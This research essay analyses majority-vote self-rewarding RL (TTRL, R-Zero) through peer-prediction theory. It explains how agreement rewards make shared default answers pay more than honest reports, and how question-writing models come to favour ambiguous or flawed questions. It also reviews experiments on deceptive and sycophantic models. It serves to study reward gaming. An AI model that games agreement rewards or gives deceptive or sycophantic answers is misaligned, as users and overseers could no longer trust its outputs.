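For the March question, the excess reward from voting depends on the answer key. A key that lists only 7 would give the same reward as the vote, 0.6, while a key that accepts all three readings would give 1. Ambiguous questions can therefore receive less reward from a vote than from a fair answer key. The rule that a vote never gives less reward than the key holds only when the key accepts a single answer.

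The model's answers to a question may also change little even when one of them gets a large advantage, because training adds up the updates from many questions and applies them to the same weights. On two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own contribution accounted for only 0.09–0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question in a training step, with the rest coming from the other questions in the batch. An advantage of 3 on the train question therefore mostly measures how strongly one sample pulls on the shared update, and the final effect depends on whether other questions pull the same way.

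### The same sample in different groups

With an answer key, a correct sample can never have a negative advantage, because its reward of 1 is at least as high as the group's average, and a wrong sample can never have a positive one. With a vote, the sign of a sample's advantage depends on which other samples happen to be in the group.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B-Base in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. For each of five questions, they fixed one correct and one incorrect response. They placed each of these in 100 groups, each with 15 other freshly drawn responses, and calculated its advantage under TTRL and three other agreement-based methods. The advantage of the same response often changed sign between groups, so training would have reinforced it in one group and suppressed it in another. They plot the results but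 don't report how often the sign changed, and five questions are too few to estimate a general rate.

Such changes should occur mostly on closely split questions. Suppose a question has two readings, which the model gives 55% and 45% of the time, and each group has 16 samples, with ties broken at random. A sample with the less common reading will be on the winning side in about 45% of groups. With a 90–10 split, that falls to about 0.02%. The vote is therefore least consistent where the mean absolute advantage is near its maximum.

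To reduce this dependence, Wang, Liu and colleagues draw 16 extra samples for each question and recombine all 32 into many groups. They estimate how often each sample would win and calculate its expected advantage from those rates. Samples that win in some groups and lose in others get smaller advantages. They prove that the squared size of a question's averaged advantages equals 1 minus a measure of how much those advantages differ between groups. Closely split questions therefore lose much of the large update that a single vote would give them.

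They tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base five times, changing only the random seed for sampling. The standard deviation of the final scores between runs, averaged over eight benchmarks, was 0.69 points for TTRL and 0.48 with the averaged advantages. Average accuracy was 34.5% for TTRL and 37.1% with the averaged advantages.

Averaging shrinks the advantages overall, so they scaled all the advantages in a batch back up by a single factor, which left unstable questions with relatively small updates. When they instead restored each question's advantages to their original size, average accuracy fell from 37.1% to 35.3%, slightly below the 35.6% they got with no rescaling. This suggests that the large updates on unstable questions did some harm, although the evidence comes from one model trained on mathematics data.

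Neither averaging nor drawing larger groups can help when a wrong answer is the model's most common one by a wide margin, because it will then be the most common answer in nearly every group.

### Do ambiguous questions actually have split votes?

The analysis so far relates the update to s. Whether ambiguous and ill-posed questions get larger updates in practice depends on the majority shares they tend to have, which can't be derived algebraically.

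Clearly worded problems can still produce weak majorities. In their study of pseudo-label errors, Wang and colleagues drew 32 samples for each of 83 American competition problems from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Across problems, the sampled answers ranged from nearly unanimous to highly fragmented. These problems have definite answers, so the weak majorities mostly reflect difficulty.

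Flawed questions seem to be more common among those with split votes, at least when a model writes the questions. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions for another and keeps those with a majority share between 0.3 and 0.8. By the fifth round of training, 39.5% of the generated questions were valid, but only 27.64% of those R-Zero kept were. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to fall within that range.

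R-Zero's range excludes the strongest majorities in the table, where updates are small, and keeps the even splits, where updates are largest. The invalid questions it kept therefore tended to have a large effect on training. But "invalid" covers flawed questions in general, so the figures don't show whether questions with several acceptable answers behave like questions with none. An ill-posed question with a strong default answer would fall outside the range, since a majority share of 0.95 gives a high average reward and a small update.

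## Why can a shared guess pay better than an honest report, and can the payment be corrected?

Paying people to match each other creates much the same incentive as rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, and the theory of such payments is older. A company that hires workers to label images or moderate comments often can't check their answers. It can instead show the same item to two workers and pay both if their answers match, a method called output agreement. Its best-known use was the ESP game, in which two online players saw the same picture, typed words for it, and scored when both typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, credit the game with collecting labels for over 100 million images.

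The theory assumes that workers give whichever report they expect to earn them the most. The same payoffs matter when training a language model, even though the model doesn't make this calculation, because training raises the probability of outputs that receive more reward.

### Two workers and one comment

Suppose two workers label the same online comments as "fine" or "abusive", and 70% of the comments are fine. Each worker reads a comment and forms an impression, which the theory calls a signal. The impression is right with probability 0.95 on a clear comment and 0.6 on an ambiguous one, such as a sarcastic remark that can be read either way. Given the true label, the two workers' impressions are independent.

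This model gives every comment a true label, so an "ambiguous" comment is one where the evidence only weakly favours that label. A comment with no right label corresponds to the limiting case of 0.5, where reading the comment gives no information about its label in the model.

Two honest workers match when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 on the clear comment and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on the ambiguous one. If both always say "fine", they match every time. Honest reports therefore earn less on ambiguous comments, so workers gain more there by switching to the shared guess. Their probability of matching rises by 0.48, compared with 0.095 on the clear comment.

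Both workers have to switch to get that gain, so it also matters whether one worker would stay honest if the other did. If nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, the strategies form an equilibrium. The table shows the situation of a worker whose impression is "abusive", the rarer label.

| | Clear comment | Ambiguous comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an impression is right | 0.95 | 0.6 |
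| Chance that two honest workers match | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| Chance of a match if both always say "fine" | 1 | 1 |
| After an impression of "abusive", chance that the comment is abusive | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| After an impression of "abusive", chance that an honest peer says "fine" | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On the clear comment, saying "abusive" matches an honest peer 85% of the time, so honesty is an equilibrium. On the ambiguous comment, the peer will probably say "fine", so a worker who thinks it is abusive earns more by saying "fine" too. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium there, even without collusion.

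This worker's impression is too weak to outweigh the 70% of comments that are fine, so "fine" is also the worker's best guess, and reporting it isn't lying in the usual sense. But the company needed the impression and doesn't get it. By Condorcet's calculation, a majority of 101 honest reports that are each 60% accurate would be right about 98% of the time, while 101 reports of "fine" are right 70% of the time.

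A worker's incentive to report honestly on the clear comment also depends on what other workers do. If more than about 41% of them always say "fine", a worker who is nearly sure the comment is abusive will still match the others more often by saying "fine".

### What a matching payment elicits

A player in the ESP game who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which players answer from their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. If only one player can tell a dachshund from other dogs, "dog" can be common knowledge but "dachshund" can't. The equilibrium is strict, so a player who alone departs from it expects to earn less.

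In the comment example, neither worker can be certain what the other saw. Their only common knowledge is the general rate of 70%, so the common-knowledge answer is "fine" for every comment, including the clear ones. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium on clear comments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an honest equilibrium in general.

The ESP game lets players give a vague answer that is still true, such as "bird". The comment workers have only two labels, so they can't report that a comment could be read either way. A vote on extracted final answers has the same limit when each answer must be a number.

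Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment scheme without outside checks can reliably elicit more than common knowledge, unless the designer assumes something about how the workers' information is related. Equilibria that reveal nothing are virtually impossible to remove. They also consider two players who each work out the best reply to the other's honest answer, then the best reply to that reply, and so on. If the players are asked for an average, reasoning this way leads them to the common-knowledge answer. If they are asked which of two outcomes is more likely, it can lead both to report the unlikely outcome, even when both are almost certain it is wrong.

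### How the default spreads from borderline items

A worker's impressions vary in strength, but the worker has to report one of a few labels. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens near the cutoff between two labels. In its example, graders form an impression of an essay on a continuous scale and report "high" if it exceeds a cutoff. Each impression is the sum of two normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one shared by all graders and one private to each grader.

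Suppose the announced cutoff is 0.1, which makes "low" the more common label by about 53% to 47%. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high", but the chance that another grader's impression exceeds 0.1 is only about 0.48, so reporting "low" pays slightly better. This problem doesn't appear in the traditional analysis, which treats all "high" impressions alike. A grader who knows only that their own impression was above the cutoff expects a match with probability 0.64.

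Graders just above the cutoff switch first, which raises the effective cutoff to perhaps 0.13. Graders just above the new cutoff then switch, raising it to 0.16, and eventually everyone reports "low". In this example, a grader is indifferent between the labels when their impression is twice the current cutoff, so the cutoff would double each round if everyone adjusted fully. After five doublings it would be 3.2, and only about 1% of impressions would count as "high". The only finite equilibrium cutoff is 0, where the labels are equally common, and any small error starts the drift in one direction or the other.

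Honest reporting first stops being the better-rewarded choice on ambiguous items. Each switch from an honest report to the common label then makes that label a safer choice on items that used to be clear.

### Subtracting agreement across different items

Two workers' reports on an item can match whether or not they read it. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used reports on other items to tell these cases apart. In the simplest version of their scheme, a worker earns 1 for matching a peer on the same item and loses 1 if their report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. The expected payment is the rate of agreement on the same item minus the rate on different items.

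Workers who always say "fine" agree on different comments as often as on the same one, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. On a batch of clear comments, honest workers say "fine" 68% of the time, so their reports on different comments match with probability 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.565. Their expected payment is 0.905 − 0.565 = 0.34. On a batch of ambiguous comments, they say "fine" 54% of the time, and their expected payment is 0.52 − 0.503, or about 0.017.

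For an impression that is right with probability p, the expected payment simplifies to

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (2p − 1)².

This is zero at p = 0.5, so workers earn nothing on a comment with no right label, however they answer. Honest reporting is now also an equilibrium on the ambiguous batch. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that this holds whenever workers' impressions are more accurate than a coin toss, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

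But the incentive on ambiguous comments is weak, because honest reports earn about a twentieth as much there as on clear ones. The company must scale up the payments to cover the effort of reading, and a scale that just makes clear comments worth reading would be about 20 times too small for ambiguous ones.

The original scheme handles two labels. With more labels, two different reports can support each other, as when one worker describes a face as "joyful" and another as "happy". Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the scheme with a rule called correlated agreement. For each pair of labels i and j, they calculate

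Δ_ij = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j).

If Δ_ij is positive, one label makes the other more likely, and the pair counts as a match. The rest of the scheme is unchanged. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the item. However, the scheme may not reward workers for making some distinctions. If "joyful" and "happy" count as matches for each other and match the same other labels, workers can use them interchangeably without losing money. This tolerance could be an advantage when an ambiguous question has two acceptable readings.

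Frongillo and colleagues found that the cutoff problem remains under the corrected payments. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme clearly improves on output agreement, because a useful cutoff can be stable and uniform reporting unstable. But in many cases only one finite cutoff is an equilibrium, and the distribution of impressions determines where it lies, so a teacher who wants a high bar for good essays may not be able to get one. Having graders use three grades, then converting those to two, gives the teacher more choice.

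### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec proposed a different correction in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each worker gives an answer and also predicts how often others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the workers predicted. If x_k is the actual share of answer k and y_k is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, a worker who answers k receives an information score of

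log(x_k / y_k).

The worker also receives a prediction score, which is highest when their prediction equals the actual shares.

This scoring restores the incentive to report honestly on the ambiguous comment. Suppose the comment is abusive and a large crowd judges it honestly, so 60% say "abusive". Workers with that impression predict that 48% will say so, and the others predict 44%, so the geometric mean of all the predictions is 46.4%. "Abusive" is therefore more common than predicted and scores log(0.6/0.464) ≈ +0.26, while "fine" scores −0.29. If the comment is instead fine, "fine" scores +0.10 and "abusive" scores −0.13.

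A worker whose impression is "abusive" gives the first case a 39% chance and the second 61%. The expected information score is +0.018 for reporting "abusive" and −0.052 for reporting "fine", so the worker does better by reporting the impression, even while thinking the comment is probably fine. If everyone reports "fine" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and the score is 0.

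Prelec's guarantee requires a large crowd. According to Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Prelec proved only that honesty pays at least as well as the other equilibria, so some of them may pay equally.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same two reports to choose an answer rather than to set a payment. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. This can recover a correct minority answer when the people who know it also know the common mistake. In the earlier question about the zeros at the end of 100 factorial, 60% of people answered 20 and 30% gave the correct answer, 24. Suppose that people who answer 24 expect 25% of others to do so, because they know the common mistake, and everyone else expects 5%. The average prediction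 for 24 is then 11%, far below its actual 30%, so the rule selects 24.

For the question about the days between two dates in March, the rule would still pick one reading, the one people most underestimated, but that doesn't make it more correct than the others.

### What the corrections leave in place

Suppose all workers agree to say "fine" when they mean "abusive" and the reverse. The same reports still match, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments don't change, and neither do truth-serum scores if the predictions are swapped too. Kong and Schoenebeck prove more generally that, for any non-trivial scheme and any such relabelling, there are circumstances in which relabelling pays at least as well as honesty. They consider these equilibria unnatural and risky because they need extreme coordination. A few items with known answers would also expose a complete swap.

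Student graders can agree on irrelevant features of an essay, such as its length and formatting, more easily than on the quality of its argument, because they can see those features at a glance. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that payments based only on reports can't rule out graders reporting on such features instead of quality. Suppose an easily observed feature varies across essays in the same statistical pattern as their quality, and graders agree on it at least as often. The payment scheme then can't distinguish reports based on the feature from reports based on quality, so they earn as much and take less effort. This holds for any scheme that works without knowing the distribution of graders' impressions in advance.

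Ambiguity itself can be the feature that both workers use. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that items look alike before anyone evaluates them, but workers can often see which comments are sarcastic. Suppose half the comments in a batch are clear and half are ambiguous, and both workers can tell which are which. The next table gives the average expected payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme when both workers follow the same strategy, for each of five strategies.

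| Strategy for clear comments | Strategy for ambiguous comments | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement on different comments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.713 | 0.524 | 0.188 |
| Honest | Always "fine" | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.221 |
| Honest | Always "abusive" | 0.953 | 0.551 | 0.401 |
| Always "fine" | Always "abusive" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "fine" | Always "fine" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

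The correction works as intended against workers who say "fine" to everything. But workers who judge clear comments honestly and give one fixed answer to ambiguous ones earn more than fully honest workers. Their best fixed answer is the rarer label, because using the two labels more evenly lowers the agreement between answers to different comments. Workers earn the most by using the labels only to report whether a comment is ambiguous.

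Honesty isn't an equilibrium in this mixed batch either, because a worker whose peers are honest does best by calling every ambiguous comment "abusive", whatever impression it gives. A company could avoid this by comparing ambiguous comments only with each other, but it would first have to identify them.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking a few reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. For the unchecked reports, they compare paying a flat amount with paying for agreement. For all the schemes they examined, under fairly natural conditions, the flat amount requires no more checks than agreement payments to make honesty the best choice. Agreement payments can require more checks because they also reward workers for coordinating on the feature that takes little effort to observe.

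### Training language models with corrected payments

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, trained a language model with a score from this literature. Their method uses three roles. One model's answer is the source, another model's answer is the target, and a third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's text with and without seeing the source. The source earns

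log P(target | source) − log P(target).

An answer therefore scores well if it makes other answers easier to predict, so one the expert could have guessed anyway adds little. If the expert in the comment example knew the correct probabilities, honest reports would score 0.32 on average for clear comments and only about 0.0006 for ambiguous ones.

Qiu and colleagues damaged a model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair it without using correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers scored the answers, paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy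 and worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

The experiment shows that the score can restore honest answers in a model that already had the knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the score can correct a sincere mistake, because the same training had little effect on undamaged models.

In separate tests, the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair of models, where chance would give 50%. The method resisted deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so a truthful source helps it more and a false one does more damage.

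Other results set limits on the method:

- **Correctness.** With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With one of 7 billion, it was −0.16. The researchers point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one.
- **Subject.** The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.
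- **Collusion.** With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the four models were deceptive. A smaller expert handled this better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

The last result resembles the problem of a wrong majority, since a shared falsehood also helps to predict other answers. To test whether the score merely rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues used models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts still detected deception well. These tests used deliberate deception, so they don't show how the score treats a default answer that every model gives in good faith.

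In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a GRPO reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. The model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each true-or-false question 64 times. It also predicted what percentage of people would say "true", as a stand-in for predicting the percentage of its own samples that would. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training with correct answers worked about as well.

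When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score and kept only the reward for surprisingly common answers, the model collapsed onto a single answer. In tests that didn't ask for a prediction, its accuracy under pressure fell by 29 percentage points. Training no longer rewarded accurate predictions, so an answer could still count as "surprisingly" common even after it dominated the group.

Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full score did, although that reward doesn't depend on the answer given. The researchers can't explain this, and it suggests the theory doesn't fully account for the main result. Robust Bayesian truth serum, which has a stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups, produced no significant reduction. On the same questions, the full score also had little effect with three of the four other base models the researchers tried. Each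 result comes from a single training run.

The truth serum has done less well as a way to choose among models' answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that when answers are hard to verify, ordinary polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample. Correcting the vote for surprise doesn't seem to solve this. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which four models judged 871 code-review items. Every variant, including the surprisingly popular rule, was less accurate than a plain majority vote, by about one percentage point. The variants improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

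In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their setting, a majority vote favours the correct answer at least as strongly on average as the surprisingly popular rule does. They argue that the surprisingly popular rule exploits systematic biases in human crowds, which are less pronounced among capable models. Their basic proof assumes that models err independently given the correct answer, which leaves out shared mistakes, but they extend their results to models whose errors are related. Their alternative, a reversed form of the surprisingly popular rule, beat majority voting in their tests.

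### Where the comparison with workers holds and where it fails

The comparison holds best for the direction in which the reward pushes. GRPO scores each sample against the others in its group, much as a worker's pay depends on a comparison with peers whose reports are already fixed. Training then makes the higher-reward answer slightly more common, which raises its expected reward in the next round. This is close to the creeping cutoff in Frongillo and colleagues' example, and it requires no intention to collude. Workers have to guess what others will do, but all samples come from the same weights, so a single update moves them together.

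The first difference is that each worker reads the comment separately, so many weak impressions can add up to a reliable judgement. Extra samples from one model only show more precisely what that model tends to say. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore treat honesty as reporting the belief the model acquired in training, even if that belief is wrong. An ideal payment scheme would lead the model to report its mistaken beliefs as faithfully as its correct ones.

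A model's default answers also differ from a lazy worker's. A lazy worker says "fine" to everything, so subtracting agreement across items removes that worker's pay. A model's default usually depends on the question. It answers 11:00 when a train's speed is missing and 20 when asked about the zeros. In the earlier vote on the train question, two samples matched with probability 0.42. Samples from unrelated questions with numerical answers would almost never match, so the correction would subtract almost nothing. If training made every sample answer 11:00, the corrected reward would rise to nearly 1, because the question's wording gives every sample the same easy cue. The correction should work better against defaults that recur across questions, such as a habit of answering "yes".

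Effort matters less for models, because ignoring the question saves a model no effort. This removes one reason to give a default answer, but not the main one in the comment example, where "fine" earns a higher reward on ambiguous comments even if reading them takes no effort.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. This makes a complete relabelling unlikely, because a model that starts out mostly truthful would have to pass through mixtures of true and false answers that receive less reward. For the same reason, the honest answer with the highest reward has no effect if the model never samples it. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers receive more reward than sycophantic ones in large groups, but don't claim to prove that GRPO will therefore make the model less sycophantic.

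A small payment gives a worker only a weak incentive, but a small average difference in reward can still produce a large GRPO update, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. On an ambiguous comment, the corrected payment, used as a reward, favours honesty only slightly on average, while individual rewards still vary by chance. The update can therefore be as large as on a clear comment, but its direction depends mostly on which samples happened to match.

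## What happens when questions are chosen for splitting the vote?

Some training systems write their own questions, and a common design rewards the question writer for splitting the solver's vote. The question writer can therefore receive more reward for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, though the solver still receives less reward on average for answering the ambiguous ones.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) introduced a version that several later systems build on. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and no existing questions or answers.

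1. The proposer writes mathematics questions. Its prompt asks for new competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
2. The solver, which doesn't change at this stage, answers each question ten times. A program finds the most common answer and its majority share, s.
3. The proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½| for the question, minus a penalty if the wording resembles other questions in the batch. GRPO then makes the better-rewarded kinds of question more likely.
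4. After five such training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 fresh questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
5. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps with a majority-vote reward. The pseudo-label comes from the ten answers in step 4 and stays fixed for the round. The proposer also supplies an answer to each question, but R-Zero doesn't use it as the label.

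The reward in step 3 is 1 when s, the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, is 0.5, and it drops by 0.2 for every 0.1 that s moves away from 0.5. It peaks at the same point as the mean absolute advantage, so the proposer gets the highest reward for questions that tend to produce large updates to the solver. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points.

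Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a lower bound on the solver's distance (a KL divergence) from the best possible behaviour under its reward. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a training constant. This bound is largest at p = ½, which suggests that questions with that success rate leave the most to learn. But success here means earning the reward, and a majority-vote reward goes to samples that agree. On a question with two readings, the best possible behaviour under that reward is to give the same reading every time.

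### Why a question with two readings pays well

The earlier example, 17 + 26, has a majority share of 0.9, so it would earn the proposer a reward of 0.2, and R-Zero would leave it out of the solver's training. The questions about the zeros, the dates in March and the train each have a majority share of 0.6, so each would earn 0.8, and R-Zero would keep all three.

A proposer can split the vote evenly by writing a problem that the solver gets right half the time, which requires matching the difficulty to the solver. It can also write an easy problem containing a phrase that the solver reads one way in half of its samples and another way in the rest. With ten samples and two equally common readings, the vote is exactly 5–5 about a quarter of the time, and the question then gets the full reward of 1. Other splits get less, so the average reward is about 0.75. About 89% of the time, the split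 falls within the range that R-Zero keeps.

As the solver improves, hard questions earn the proposer less reward, while ambiguous ones can keep earning the same amount. Suppose the solver starts by getting a certain kind of counting problem right half of the time, with its other answers split among various mistakes. If it learns to get 90% right, the proposer's average reward for such problems falls from about 0.75 to 0.20, and the proposer earns more by moving on to harder ones. Better arithmetic doesn't change how the solver reads "between 3 March and 10 March", so questions like this keep earning about 0.75 as long as the two readings stay evenly split.

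Training on pseudo-labels could lead the model to settle on one reading, but an even split would push it only weakly towards either. The vote would pick one reading for some date questions and the other for the rest, so the updates would largely cancel. With a 60–40 split, about 69% of the questions R-Zero keeps would be labelled with the more common reading. Training would then gradually favour that reading, and the proposer's reward would fall. An ambiguous question therefore keeps getting a high reward only if the model stays almost evenly split between its readings. This is an inference from the reward formula, because the available measurements count flawed questions in each round but don't track any one type over time.

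### Do flawed questions build up?

Huang and colleagues expected the filter in step 4 to remove many flawed questions, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. When they removed the filter, the solver's average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. They attribute part of this loss to training on flawed questions.

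Their argument works for flawed questions whose answers scatter. If a missing number leads ten samples to eight different answers, the majority share will be below 0.3 unless one answer appears three times. But a flawed question with two or three popular answers stays within the range. For example, a contradictory question might ask for the diagonal of the earlier rectangle, which has sides of 3 and 4 and an area of 15. Samples that use both sides answer 5, while samples that use the side of 3 and the area answer √34.

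*Questioning the Questions* measured how many flawed questions R-Zero produces. The researchers ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for five rounds, drew 200 questions at random from each round's output, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

The earlier estimate that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter (which in this study kept majority shares up to 0.8) comes from the ratio of invalid to valid questions before and after filtering. Before the filter, 39.5% of questions were valid, so there were 60.5/39.5 = 1.53 invalid questions for each valid one. Of the kept questions, 27.64% were valid, so there were 72.36/27.64 = 2.62. The filter can change this ratio only by passing the two kinds at different rates, so dividing 2.62 by 1.53 gives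 the relative pass rate of about 1.7.

With 200 questions per round, the valid share has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, far smaller than the 37-point fall. The ratio of 1.7 is less certain. The paper doesn't report how many questions passed the filter, but 34 valid questions out of 123 would give exactly 27.64%. If those 123 came from the same sample of 200, the filter kept 34 of 79 valid questions (43%) and 89 of 121 invalid ones (74%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates would then run from about 1.3 to 2.3.

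This interval doesn't account for mistakes by the judge. If GPT-5.6-Sol's mistakes were random, the true ratio would probably be higher than 1.7, because random errors make the two groups look more alike. But if it tended to call hard questions invalid, the true ratio would be lower, since hard questions also split the vote.

The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' account of low agreement. The filter rejects questions at both ends of the agreement range, including clear questions that the solver answers consistently. It could remove many flawed questions at the low end and still lower the share of valid questions if it removes a larger number of valid ones at the high end. This would also explain how the filter can improve the solver's scores while raising the proportion of invalid questions, since questions with near-unanimous answers add little to training.

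The researchers also collected 2,240 questions from R-Zero's solver training sets, of which GPT-5.6-Sol judged 1,317 invalid. About 70% of the invalid questions were ill-posed, because they contained contradictions (28.9%), had no solution (27.5%) or lacked information (13.7%). Another 23.9% were ambiguous. The ratio of 1.7 therefore mostly describes ill-posed questions, and it could be higher or lower for ambiguous ones alone.

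### What repairing the questions changed

The same researchers tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions each, with the same 766 valid questions in both. One set also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with the same settings.

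The two solvers performed similarly at first and then diverged. The solver trained with the invalid questions finished with an average of 46.54 over seven mathematics benchmarks, while the one trained with the repaired questions finished with 49.91. The untrained model had scored 46.17, so the solver trained with the invalid questions had gained almost nothing by the end.

This is the most direct evidence that flawed questions matter in this kind of training, but it doesn't show how. The invalid questions may have taught the solver bad habits, or they may have taught it nothing while the repaired ones taught it something useful. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would help separate these explanations. The repairs also came from a much stronger model, which may have improved the questions in other ways, such as making the wording clearer.

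Invalid questions made up 40% of the unrepaired set, but 72% of the questions that passed the filter in R-Zero's fifth round. If the harm grows with the share of invalid questions, the experiment may understate that harm in later rounds.

### Are the labels wrong because the questions are harder or because they are flawed?

A pseudo-label may be wrong because the question is hard or because it has no single right answer. Three research groups have measured how often pseudo-labels match reference answers over several rounds, and all found a decline.

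In *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one model writes questions, answers them and criticises its own answers. AERO doesn't normally train on majority votes, but the paper reports how accurate they would have been on its questions. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison version of its system, DiagEvo, with R-Zero's proposer reward and a similar agreement filter. The table gives the percentage of pseudo-labels that matched the reference answers.

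| System and model size | Source of reference answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters | GPT-4o | 79 | 69 | 63 | – | – |
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters | Gemini | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | – |
| AERO, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| DiagEvo comparison version, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.8-Max, checked by people | 83 | – | – | – | 65 |

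Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in R-Zero to harder questions. They tested a copy of the solver saved after the first round, and it matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round questions. Since the solver was the same, the questions must have changed.

But a larger number of flawed questions would lower this figure too. On the train question, the solver might assume 60 km/h and GPT-4o 80 km/h, and the comparison would count the solver's answer as wrong. The untrained base model also showed a smaller and less regular change, matching GPT-4o on 48%, 52.5% and 44% of the questions from the three rounds.

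The two sets of reference answers for R-Zero give quite different estimates of label accuracy. In the third round, the labels matched GPT-4o's answers 63% of the time and Gemini's 48.8%. Some of the gap may come from different samples of questions or from mistakes by either model. We would also expect a gap if many of the questions had no determinate answer, because strong models would then fill in the missing details differently.

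Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in AERO to harder questions, without measuring how many were valid. AERO chooses questions using a different measure of disagreement from R-Zero's. It calculates the entropy of 16 answers, divides it by log₂ 16 = 4, and keeps questions that score between 0.3 and 0.7. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 0.25, so AERO rejects the question as one the model has already mastered. An even split among three answers scores about 0.40, so AERO keeps the question. R-Zero therefore gives its top reward to a question whose answers split evenly between two readings, while AERO rejects that question but can keep one with three readings.

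DiagEvo has the best reference answers, because people checked and corrected them, and its figures still show an 18-point fall. On the same fifth-round questions, label accuracy was 72% for a solver whose proposer also received a record of the solver's past mistakes. It was 75% when the filter also required the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. That rule rejects even splits between two readings but would accept the March question, where the vote was 6–3–1.

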